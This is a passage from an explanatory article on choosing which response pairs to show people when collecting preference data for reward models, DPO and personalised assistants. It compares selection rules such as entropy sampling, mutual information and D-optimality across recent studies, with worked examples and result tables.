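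mutual information = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if we knew the weights

This method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The first term is high when we can't predict the answer. The second is low when a user with any particular set of weights would answer predictably. The rule therefore selects questions that the person can answer clearly but whose answers we can't yet predict.

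Suppose a user cares almost entirely about brevity or almost entirely about warmth, and we think the two are equally likely. If we show two identical responses, either kind of user is equally likely to choose each one. Both terms are 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If we instead show a short, cool response and a long, warm one, the first kind of user might choose the short response 95 per cent of the time and the second kind 5 per cent of the time. We still can't predict the answer, so the first term is again 0.69. But the second term falls to 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49.

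The next table applies all four rules to the three pairs. To calculate mutual information, we assume that our uncertainty about the weights follows a normal distribution.

| Rule | A | B | C | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | A |
| Predicted score difference | 0.14 | 1.39 | 0.96 | B |
| D-optimal gain | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.37 | B |
| Mutual information | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.15 | B |

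Entropy sampling picks the least useful pair. Houlsby and colleagues explain that it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about the weights, which more answers can reduce, from randomness in the answers, which remains however many answers are collected. As a result, it can keep selecting noisy pairs near the point of indifference. Maximum difference also picks B, but for a different reason from the last two rules, and it would keep picking B as long as B had the largest predicted gap.

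D-optimality and mutual information agree because half the D-optimal gain is approximately an upper bound on the mutual information, as Kirsch and Gal (2022) show in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*. Here, half the gain is 0.005, 0.25 and 0.19, slightly above the mutual information for B and C. The approximation treats our uncertainty as normally distributed, and Kirsch and Gal warn that it can be arbitrarily bad, especially with little data.

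They also warn against the shortcut of adding up the values of p(1 − p)xᵀΣx to choose several pairs at once. Two copies of pair B would score 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, and B with C would score 0.64 + 0.45 = 1.09, so the shortcut would select the same comparison twice. The determinant accounts for the overlap, rising to 2.28 with two copies of B and to 2.38 with B and C.

Finding the exact best set of pairs takes too much computation when the pool is large, so developers usually add one pair at a time. Guo and colleagues cite a guarantee that this method gains at least 63 per cent as much as the best possible set, as measured by their criterion.

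Estimates of mutual information also depend on modeling correctly why answers vary. If people are split between two tastes, a model with one shared set of weights may treat their disagreement as uncertainty that more questions would resolve.

### Questions that people can answer

A question that would be informative if answered correctly can be too hard for a person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot whose owner might prefer any speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. A rule that tries to eliminate half the possible speeds would offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, but the owner can't tell those two speeds apart.

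They criticized volume removal, a popular rule in robotics that picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability from the set of possible preferences. They proved that this rule gives two identical options the highest possible score. They argued that the rule had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck on one that scored lower but was more informative. Mutual information gives identical options the lowest possible score. In their simulations and a study with a real robot, users found the questions chosen by mutual information easier, and the robot also learned faster in simulation.

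Any rule that favours pairs with uncertain answers will tend to select close pairs, which people judge least reliably. The standard response is to include this noise in the model, as the Bradley-Terry model already does to some extent. If one response scores 0.1 points higher than another, the model gives only a 52 per cent probability that a person will prefer it, and the Fisher information takes this into account. Bıyık and colleagues also extended their model to allow the answer "About Equal", so that a person who sees no difference doesn't have to guess.

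If people are less reliable than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the information in a comparison depends on how their errors arise. In the ability model, a comparison by an annotator with ability θ provides information θ²p(1 − p)xxᵀ, so on a near-even pair an annotator with ability 0.5 provides about a quarter as much information as one with ability 1. If ability drops when two responses are hard to tell apart, selection should move away from close pairs.

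Occasional careless answers have the opposite effect. If one answer in ten is a coin flip, the information about the score gap falls by 19 per cent at even odds, by 27 per cent at p = 0.8 and by 75 per cent at p = 0.98. On a one-sided pair, much of the information comes from the rare surprising choice, which is often a mistake when annotators are careless. The reply that the model can include noise therefore holds only if the developer knows roughly what kind of noise it is.

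### When the goal is to pick the winner

D-optimality is meant to make the estimated weights accurate, but a developer may care more about predicting which response wins. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these goals call for different questions. Suppose we are confident that one pair's score gap lies between 1 and 5, and that another's lies between −0.5 and 0.7. The first interval is much wider, but it is entirely above zero, so we already know which response wins. The second includes zero, so that pair still needs answers. D-optimality and the related G-optimality, which minimises the largest variance among the predictions, depend on the widths of such intervals but not on where they lie.

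Their simple rule subtracts the size of the estimated score gap from the half-width of its confidence interval and picks the pair with the largest result. In the example, the first pair gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the second gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the rule picks the second.

They also analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small score gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based on width alone spreads its questions evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² answers. Their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

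The argument is sound if every winner matters equally. But when two responses are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one hurts the user very little, and finding out which is better can use much of the budget. Zhao and Jun must assume that no pair is exactly tied, because no number of answers could identify the winner of a true tie. They justify their goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, and they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

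### When the current estimate is wrong

All the Fisher information formulas contain p, which depends on the weights we are trying to learn, so we have to choose comparisons using our current estimate of those weights. Statisticians call such designs locally optimal, because they are best only if the estimate is about right.

Kahle and colleagues' conditions imply that if the responses' scores in the plain Bradley-Terry model are evenly spaced and at least about 1.06 points apart, the D-optimal design compares only neighbours in the ranking. But we can't tell which responses are neighbours without the ranking that the comparisons are supposed to reveal.

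A bad early estimate can also make the question that would correct it look uninformative. Suppose a user has no preference about brevity but happened to choose the shorter response in the first few pairs, so the estimated weight has risen to 3. For pair B, the model now predicts that the user will choose the shorter response with probability 0.998. If the variance of the weight is still 1, the apparent gain from asking is 0.01, whereas at the true weight of 0 it would be 0.69.

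One remedy is to run a small screening experiment first, as Kahle and colleagues suggest, and choose the design after seeing its results. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm also starts with a warm-up phase. Another option is to leave out p(1 − p), as Guo and colleagues do, so that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on an estimate of the weights. However, this favours extreme pairs. In the earlier example, a pair with a difference of (8, 0) would rank above both B and C under this rule, although its answer is 99.6 per cent predictable and its actual D-optimal gain is only 0.22.

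Global criteria use more than the current estimate. The psychometricians Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying proposed one for school tests in 1996. It measures how well an answer would distinguish the current estimate from other values in a range around it, and the range narrows as answers come in. In the brevity example, pair B distinguishes a weight of 3 from a weight of 0 very well, so it would score highly if the range included 0.

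A Bayesian criterion averages the gain over all plausible weights. If we thought weights of 0 and 3 were equally likely, the average gain from pair B would be 0.35, and we would probably ask about that pair. Mutual information has the same advantage when we compute it from the full range of plausible weights.

*Multidimensional Bayesian adaptive testing* (Fink, König and Frey, 2026) tested this approach in simulated tests of three traits. The conventional version applied D-optimality to single best estimates of the person's traits and the items' parameters. The Bayesian version averaged the criterion over 400 plausible sets of values. The Bayesian version had less bias and usually smaller errors, especially for people with very high or very low trait levels. The conventional version was slightly more accurate for people in the middle. Each step took about 0.4 seconds.

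The simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better questions, because the two versions also calculated the final trait estimates differently. The authors attribute the improvement to accounting for errors in the item parameters. But calibrating the items on 1,000 people instead of 250 made little difference to the bias, which suggests that these errors weren't the main cause of the bias.

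Reward models are neural networks with far too many parameters to compute an exact information matrix. Shen and colleagues therefore apply the formulas only to the final layer, treating the output of the earlier layers as fixed features. Training changes those features, so a covariance matrix calculated before an update may be inaccurate after it. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues note that researchers haven't fully studied how good such local approximations are.

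A comparison can also give information about something other than human preferences. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers data in which language models supply some of the judgments. Suppose a judge model has a bias toward long answers, added to the human preference we want to learn. Its judgment on a pair that differs only in length gives information about the sum of the preference and the bias, and we can't separate the two without other evidence. With the ordinary formula, we would still count all of it as information about people.

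Du and colleagues subtract the part that the judge's bias could explain before they rank the pairs. Their design reduced the average loss from choosing responses with the learned model by 29.1 per cent compared with a similar design without this correction. But the correction relies on a learned description of the bias, and they show that errors in that description can reverse the advantage.

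## Choosing comparisons for a shared reward model

A developer who wants one reward model for everybody can apply these selection rules to a large pool of response pairs, but doesn't have the calibrated item bank that a school test relies on. Most of the pairs contain responses that nobody has judged, so the current reward model has to predict each response's score from its text. If the reward model is poor, the rules will therefore also select poor pairs for people to compare next.

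Labels also arrive in batches. A computerised adaptive test updates its estimate after every answer, but annotators label tens or hundreds of pairs before the developer retrains the reward model, so the developer has to choose the whole batch using one estimate.

A school test also has a different purpose, which is to measure the pupil accurately. A developer wants the language model trained with the reward model to give good responses, so precise parameter estimates are useful only if they help with that. The best data can also depend on the language model. *ActiveDPO* (2025) describes training two language models on each of three sets of human comparisons, and the best set differed between the models.

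### D-optimal selection with a reward model as annotator

In an early application of optimal design to this problem, *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) consider a set of questions, each with a list of answers that people either rate one by one or rank. Their method calculates each list's share of the budget in advance, so early feedback doesn't affect later questions. They prove limits on the prediction and ranking errors and believe the method is close to optimal, but they don't prove that no method could do much better.

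Shen and colleagues tested adaptive selection on Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, with 40,000 training prompts and ten responses to each. They repeated the experiments with three open language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The reward model was a small neural network that took embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the prompt and response, as its input. Each round had four steps:

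1. Draw 500 prompts at random. Ten responses make 45 possible pairs per prompt, or 22,500 in all, from which they sampled 20,000 candidates.
2. Use a selection rule to choose a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs.
3. Label the batch.
4. Retrain the whole reward model and start again.

They compared eight rules. Two were versions of D-optimality, one counting only the information in the new batch and the other also counting the information in earlier labels. Both used the features from the reward model's last layer. The other rules included entropy sampling, maximum difference and a version of BALD for batches. One rule, similar to that of Mukherjee and colleagues, left out p(1 − p) and maximised only the spread of the feature differences. Another selected a coreset, a small set of pairs meant to train nearly the same model as the full pool.

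The tests of each reward model used 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. They measured how well the model ranked the responses to each prompt and how good its top choice was. Over five random seeds, the two D-optimal rules did best on both measures and varied least from run to run. Both rules also did better with smaller batches, which let the model update more often. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

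Existing reward models, not people, chose the preferred response in each pair and also provided the "true" scores for the final test. A reward model gives each response a single score, so unidimensionality holds by construction, and the labels contain no differences in taste between annotators. The experiment shows that D-optimality can recover an existing scoring function from fewer labels, but it does not test whether the saving is as large with human annotators.

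The same caution applies to another of their results. Every rule became more efficient when the pool included comparisons between responses to different prompts, and entropy sampling improved the most. This is probably because close pairs for the same prompt are often similar responses, while a close pair from two prompts can differ in many ways and so provides more information. But although a reward model can compare a poem with an answer about tax by scoring both, a person may not know which is "better".

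### How to choose a whole batch

Instead of building up a batch one pair at a time, Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They give every candidate a weight of 1, as if the whole pool were going to be labelled, and calculate how fast the determinant would fall if they reduced each weight. If M is the information matrix of the whole pool, differentiating its determinant gives each pair a score proportional to

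p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x

The method then selects the pairs with the highest scores. Each score is the same quantity as in the D-optimal gain, but uses the covariance we would have after labelling everything.

Suppose the pool contains 100 copies of a pair that differs only in brevity and two copies of a pair that differs only in warmth. The copies share the information in their direction equally, so each brevity pair scores 1/100 and each warmth pair scores 1/2. Choosing the two highest-scoring pairs would select both warmth pairs and provide no information about brevity, whereas the exact D-optimal batch would contain one of each. Shen and colleagues also mention drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores. Each group's scores sum to 1, so the first draw would be equally likely to come from either group.

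The approach also depends on good features. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that selection based on the last layer may need embeddings with a lot of signal and little noise. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from better design choices, especially starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do well to improve the starting model before refining the selection rule.

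### A test on recorded human choices

Zhao and Jun tested selection on the human labels recorded in Anthropic's dataset. They froze the language model that produced the embeddings, trained only a final layer of weights, and requested labels in batches of 50. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

The paper's own rule was the most accurate throughout. Uncertainty sampling, which is the same as entropy sampling here, was slow at first but later nearly caught up. D-optimality did well early on but then struggled to improve, which the paper attributes to its not using the labels it had collected.

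This result doesn't directly contradict that of Shen and colleagues. The competing rules were different, and Zhao and Jun measured how often the reward model picked the right winner, which favours a rule designed to find winners. In a second test, each reward model chose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. Zhao and Jun's rule again did best on average, but its advantage over D-optimality was smaller than over some other rules, and some confidence intervals included zero.

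The experiment simulated the selection using recorded human labels. Each pair had only one label, so the experiment couldn't show whether people find the selected pairs harder to judge or answer them more carelessly.

### Rankings of a fixed set of items

Some of the largest reported savings come from simulations that rank a fixed set of items. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated comparisons, including ties, among 100 imaginary items with true values drawn from a bell curve. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records. The method pairs items at random in the first round. In later rounds, it pairs items to maximize p(1 − p) and discards pairs whose outcome it can already predict.

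With about 550 comparisons, Swiss InfoGain's estimates correlated better with the true values than those from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs. They also beat two methods that compared all 4,950 possible pairs and reached a correlation of about 0.96. In a second experiment, with budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and 100 random seeds, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the Bradley-Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe this as about 86 per cent greater data efficiency.

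It is hard to tell how much of this saving comes from the pairing rule. Since p(1 − p) falls steadily as the score gap grows, choosing the opponent with the highest p(1 − p) is the same as choosing the one with the closest estimated score. The ordinary Swiss system also pairs opponents with similar scores, so the advantage over it must come from something else, such as how the method estimates scores or how many comparisons it makes. None of the reported methods fits a Bradley-Terry model to the tournament's pairs, which would have separated the effect of the pairs from that of the scoring.

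The rule also suits this setting better than it would suit a reward model. Each of the 100 items has its own score, so comparing two items with close scores gives information about both scores, however similar the items are. A reward model scores responses through shared features, so the rule would have the same weakness there as entropy sampling.

Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (October 2026) studied how to select comparisons for the same kind of problem in more detail in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. Their application is school marking, where teachers compare pairs of essays instead of giving each a mark. They simulated sets of 5 to 25 essays at five noise levels and compared random selection, entropy sampling and several other rules over 50 runs.

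For each possible next comparison, three of the rules calculate how the estimates would change after either answer, then choose the pair with the largest expected improvement. The rules define improvement differently. One of them measures it by how far apart the essays' scores are relative to their uncertainty.

Entropy sampling recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise, but the separation rule did better at the highest noise level. With ten essays and 100 comparisons, the separation rule's ranking put a median of 7% of pairs in the wrong order, against 9% for entropy sampling. Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute this to entropy sampling's tendency to select noisy pairs. Entropy sampling still gave better estimates of the uncertainty in each essay's rank.

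With 15 essays and 450 comparisons, entropy sampling also used only 49 per cent of the possible pairs, although the proof that the estimates converge to the truth requires every pair to keep appearing. Choosing one pair in five at random raised coverage to 72 per cent but didn't make the final ranking more accurate.

They also replaced 30 per cent of the answers with coin flips, and at moderate noise the median error stayed at 0.044. They propose replacing some paid judgements with coin flips to save money. However, a coin flip contains no information about the essays, so leaving those questions out would save the same money, and there is no reason to expect a worse ranking.

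### Random choice in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so selection rules have to use the language model itself. The model's implicit reward for a response depends on how much more likely it is to produce that response than it was before training. A rule can compare the implicit rewards of two responses or measure the entropy of the model's responses to a prompt.

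Researchers disagree on which way to use the first of these. *CoAct* (2026) describes a baseline, taken from a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues, that picks the pairs whose winner the model is least certain about. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) follows the same 2024 paper but picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, whose winner the model is most certain about.

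Oh and colleagues compared their rule with random choice in online DPO, where the language model being trained keeps producing new responses to compare. The rule first selected the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest difference. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. AI judges both labeled the pairs and scored the results.

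The table shows the percentage of the time that the trained model's responses beat the starting model's on harmlessness. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Model | Skywork judge, random | Skywork judge, active | GPT-5-mini judge, random | GPT-5-mini judge, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 72.7 | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 | 61.5 | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 73.6 | 72.7 | 68.5 | 65.1 |

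Random choice did as well as active selection or better in almost every case. It was also much faster, with a cycle of selection and training taking 9 seconds rather than 181. Oh et al. suggest that a modern language model needs so little steering, and produces such relevant candidates, that a random sample is already informative.

Active selection did help in one respect, by preserving Gemma 2B's accuracy on general benchmarks when two weaker reward models acted as judges. With random selection, some runs collapsed and average accuracy fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, whereas with active selection it hardly changed. Active selection also had higher average win rates in several of these unstable cases, but such win rates mean little. In one run, the model ended up giving only empty responses, and the judge still rated them above the starting model's responses more than 70 per cent of the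 time.

The study is good evidence against this particular rule for small models. It didn't test D-optimality or any rule that tries to keep the selected pairs diverse, and, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, none of the labels came from people. Label noise may also matter, since *ActiveDPO* predicts that selection methods will perform about equally on very noisy data.

### When a better reward model doesn't help

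In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses to each prompt from 30 open models, used a selection rule to choose two responses, and had a language model judge which was better. They then trained a reward model on the resulting dataset and, separately, fine-tuned a language model on it with DPO, so their results show whether pairs that are good for a reward model are also good for a language model.

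The most relevant rule for adaptive testing is InfoMax, which picks the pair of responses for which the probability that one beats the other is most uncertain. Two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, favor pairs with a large difference in quality. DRTS draws plausible scores for the responses and pairs a response that scores highest with one that scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which an optimistic estimate gives one response the largest advantage over the other. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a very small Qwen model with one from a much larger Qwen model, and treats the larger model's response as better.

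The next table gives the improvement over the starting model. The first column of figures is an average over four benchmarks, and the second is the score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| Rule | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 |

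InfoMax gave a slightly better reward model than random choice, but a clearly worse language model when the same pairs were used for DPO. The reward model difference of 0.019 is just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. DeltaQwen gave the best language model and by far the worst reward model, so a developer who judged the datasets only by reward model would have ranked the best one for DPO last.

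DPO learns by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If both responses are excellent, it still steers the model away from one of them. A pair with a large quality gap gives a clearer training signal, even if the preferred response was easy to predict. DeltaQwen collected no judgements, so it succeeded because its pairs were good training examples, not because it measured preferences more efficiently.

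Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs. About half of the average gain from DRTS came from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also beat random choice on the other three. The ranking of the rules depends partly on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, random choice did much better than it had with DPO, although it needed a large dataset, and DeltaQwen did much worse.

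Oh and colleagues also picked pairs with large differences but gained nothing. This may be because their responses all came from one small model and probably differed much less than the responses Melikidze and colleagues chose from, which came from 30 models of very different quality. The implicit reward of a model in training may also be a poor guide to quality.

Developers who train a separate reward model can't assume that a more accurate one will produce a better language model either. The experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) included a reward model that ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave all the responses similar scores. Training with it produced a worse language model than training with some less accurate reward models. The further a response's score is above those of the alternatives, the more reinforcement learning increases its probability.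 If a good response scores 0.51 and a bad one 0.50, the order is right, but training shifts the language model only very weakly towards the good response.

This affects the choice between D-optimality and Zhao and Jun's rule, because only D-optimality keeps refining a score gap once the winner is clear. But the spread of scores also depends on which responses the language model tends to produce, and none of these selection rules accounts for that.

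## Adaptive questions for a single user

A system that learns one person's taste is the closest counterpart to an adaptive test. The developer uses many people's answers to work out what each pair of responses measures, then asks a new user a few chosen questions to estimate that user's preferences. A user may tolerate only ten or twenty questions, so most of the system's information has to come from other people.

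Shenfeld and colleagues built such a system, called Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF). It is a taste model in which a neural network computes the same features for everyone and only the weights differ between users.

### Calibrating the pairs

In PReF, calibrating a pair of responses means estimating how much the two differ on each feature. The developer knows neither these differences nor the users' weights, and has to estimate both from the same choices:

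1. Put the choices in a table with one row per user and one column per pair. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if not.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the table. This gives every user and every pair a short list of numbers. Multiplying a user's list by a pair's list, entry by entry, and adding up the results comes as close as possible to the table.
3. Train the network to predict each pair's numbers from the text of the prompt and the responses.
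4. Adjust the network and the users' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, with a penalty on large weights.

The decomposition provides a starting point for step 4. Because that step multiplies two sets of unknowns, it can get stuck on a poor solution that no small adjustment improves. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random numbers instead, results varied much more between runs, particularly for new users.

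The network can compute features for a pair of responses that nobody has judged, whereas an exam question's difficulty is unknown until people have answered it. A developer could therefore add responses from a newer language model to the item bank without calibrating them first, as long as the new responses differ from one another in the same ways as the old ones.

The decomposition works only if different people have judged the same pairs. If every pair has just one judge, no two rows of the table have an entry in the same column. Filling the blanks with zeros then puts the rows at right angles to each other, and the decomposition gives each user a separate dimension instead of finding shared tastes. If Anna prefers a short answer about tax and Ben prefers a long one about poetry, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the people or from the pairs. Similarly, if two exams have no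 questions or pupils in common, we can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the pupils or from the questions.

Most public datasets lack this overlap. In PRISM, people rated responses in their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, using their real profiles, and judge a common set of pairs. Fifty simulated users judged each pair. This produced about 110,000 judgements from 1,500 users and filled about 3 per cent of the table of users and pairs. Any two users shared only two or three pairs on average, so calibration can evidently work with a sparse table as long as many users link the pairs.

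Collecting the same table from people would require 1,500 people to judge about 73 pairs each. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, this would cost between $11,000 and $77,000. That is expensive for a research group, but a company that already buys preference data could easily afford it and would only have to pay once for all its users.

### Placing a new user

Once the developer freezes the network, the new user's weights are the only unknowns. Estimating them is an ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. The penalty on large weights acts like a prior centred on zero.

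To choose the next pair, PReF looks for the one whose predicted score gap could be furthest from the truth, given the answers so far. If x is the feature difference and Σ is the covariance matrix of the current estimate, this is the pair with the largest

xᵀΣx

This is the variance term from the D-optimal gain without the factor p(1 − p) for the new pair. PReF includes that factor when computing the information from earlier answers. The rule is simple to apply, but leaving the factor out for the new pair can favour questions with predictable answers. If all the candidate differences have the same length, the best pair differs in the direction where the estimate is least certain. PReF can then generate two responses that differ in that direction instead of searching a bank.

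Suppose the features are brevity and warmth, and both weights start at 0 with a variance of 1. The first pair differs by 2 points on brevity, and the user picks the shorter response. The estimated brevity weight rises to 0.52 and its variance falls to 0.56. The warmth weight still has a variance of 1, so the next pair should differ in warmth. If the user had picked the longer response, the brevity weight would have fallen to −0.52 with the same variance, so the next question would have been the same.

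### Fifteen chosen answers or forty random ones

In PReF's test of question selection, 15 chosen pairs gave the same performance as more than 40 random ones, about 2.7 times as many. Calibration reduced the number of questions by a larger factor, since a reward model trained only on one user's answers needed over 500 comparisons, about 25 times as many as PReF.

The answers behind these figures came from language models playing users. In Attributes, one of the two datasets, each user was GPT-4o told to prefer two kinds of response, such as concise and formal ones. Combining two of seven attributes, each with two directions, gave 84 users, who all judged the same 100 pairs. These users suit the method unusually well because their tastes consist of a couple of shared features.

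On the re-judged PRISM data, PReF also did better than instructions the participants had written themselves. PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7 per cent of the time after five answers, compared with 61.9 per cent for responses based on the participants' instructions. A language model again judged the responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers from among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the person's taste. In the other 15, they compared GPT-4o's normal response with a version rewritten to suit that taste. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57.4 to 76.6 per cent). Some chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

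This is encouraging, especially since the features came from the simulated users in Attributes. But no volunteers answered randomly chosen questions, so the study can't show that choosing questions adaptively helped. It also didn't compare these answers with ones rewritten for somebody else's taste, so part of the 67 per cent could reflect a general liking for rewritten answers.

Later tests by another group were less favourable to PReF. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using a fixed set of answers from each user. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users with very diverse tastes, PReF predicted 94.4 per cent of choices by users in its training data but only 81.1 per cent of choices by new users. Its features evidently fitted the people it had learned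 from much better than others. A single reward model for everybody predicted 90.5 per cent of the new users' choices.

Real users' choices are also much harder to predict than simulated ones. On the original PRISM data, the single shared model correctly predicted 60.2 per cent of new users' choices, and three other personalised methods scored between 58.8 and 60.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues' method did best, but the large gains seen with simulated users mostly disappeared.

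*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing questions in an earlier experiment with real people. The topic was which news articles people want to read. GPT-4 listed ten relevant features, such as whether an article discusses science. Each question compared two options with two features each, which allows 990 comparisons. A Bayesian model picked the comparison with the highest mutual information, and GPT-4 turned it into a readable question with example articles.

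About 40 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real articles. When the same model made the predictions, they were better with the Bayesian questions than with pairwise questions GPT-4 had chosen by itself. This is good evidence that a statistical model can choose better questions than GPT-4, but this experiment didn't test randomly chosen questions either.

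### Predicting answers to questions nobody asked

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), a method that asks users about their preferences directly. In the paper's opening example, a physical therapist and a patient both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomical detail and the patient wants plain instructions, but neither says so. CAPE asks the user five questions about criteria such as humour or technical detail. The user answers on a scale from 1 to 5 or expresses no strong preference. CAPE then predicts the user's preferences on all the criteria, and GPT-4.1 writes a response to match.

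CAPE can predict preferences a user hasn't been asked about because preferences tend to be correlated. The developer first fits a population model to complete profiles from many users. In the easiest version to follow, the model sorts people into types.

Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. A conversational tone appeals to 80 per cent of casual users and 20 per cent of formal ones, and humour appeals to 70 per cent of casual users and 20 per cent of formal ones. If a new user asks for a conversational tone, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the user is casual from 0.5 to 0.8. The predicted chance that the user wants humour then rises from 45 to 60 per cent. The calculation assumes that a user's answers are independent within each type.

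Information gain is the mutual information between the user's answer and the user's type. Before the question about tone, the entropy of the type is 0.69. Either answer lowers it to 0.50, so the gain is 0.19. Suppose that 55 per cent of casual users and 45 per cent of formal users want worked examples. The chance of a "yes" is again 50 per cent, but the gain is only 0.005, because the answer hardly separates the types. Entropy sampling would rate the two questions equally.

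The best-performing version of CAPE uses linear regression instead of types. It predicts each criterion from the user's answers on 14 others, with about 12,000 parameters across all four test domains. The next table compares it with a method that uses the population's average preferences and asks no questions, and with a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. A score of 0 corresponds to a response written without information about the user, and 100 to the oracle, a response written with the user's complete profile.

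| Domain | Population average | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

CAPE reached 77 to 87 per cent of the oracle score after five questions. The population average alone reached 72 to 82 per cent, so the questions added only four to six points.

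Choosing the questions well accounted for little of that gain. After five questions, adaptive choice had closed 24 per cent of the remaining gap and random choice 21 per cent. Random choice needed a sixth question to match that. The average gap was about 25 points, so the advantage was less than one point. On the judge's original scale of 1 to 5, the best adaptive rule beat random choice by 0.01 in every domain, no more than the variation between runs. By contrast, when Bose and colleagues removed the correlations between criteria, the score stayed close to the population average however many questions they asked.

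The selection rule may be part of the reason. It picks the question that should most reduce the variance of the predictions for the other criteria. In the regression version, that variance consists of the uncertainty in the regression's coefficients and a noise term that stays the same whatever the user has answered. The formula therefore doesn't capture how much an answer narrows down this user's preferences. A better formula might have a larger advantage over random choice, which leaves room for improvement because users cared about only two to four of the 15 criteria. For a user who cared about three, five random questions would cover one on average.

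CAPE's users were also language models, which answered from a written profile. Real people may not know their preferences as well. In the study by Handa and colleagues, people's rankings of the ten features poorly predicted which articles they then chose. If the same is true of response styles, asking people to compare two responses may work better than asking them to use a scale from 1 to 5. Complete profiles for the population model would also be harder to collect from people, since each person would have to answer every question in the bank.

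### What makes the choice of question matter

PReF needed 15 questions instead of 40, and CAPE needed five instead of six. The two experiments measured different things, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large difference.

One difference between PReF and CAPE is the quality of a random question. In PReF, a random pair of responses may differ very little, or only in ways that earlier answers have already covered. PReF can instead pick or generate a pair that differs greatly on the feature it has the least information about. Every CAPE question asks about one criterion directly, so a random one is seldom badly designed, although the user may not care about its subject.

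PReF and CAPE also start with different information about the population. PReF has the features that people's tastes depend on, but it starts every new user's weights at zero and treats the weights as unrelated. It has to learn from the user's answers that someone who likes formal responses also dislikes jokes. CAPE has already learned such patterns from other users, so each answer affects many predictions, and several different questions can lead to much the same conclusion.

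Calibration therefore matters more than adaptive choice in CAPE. Adaptive choice matters much more in PReF than in CAPE, but calibration still seems to save more. Even if the 25-fold saving over separate models includes the factor of 2.7 from choosing pairs, calibration accounts for the remaining factor of about nine.

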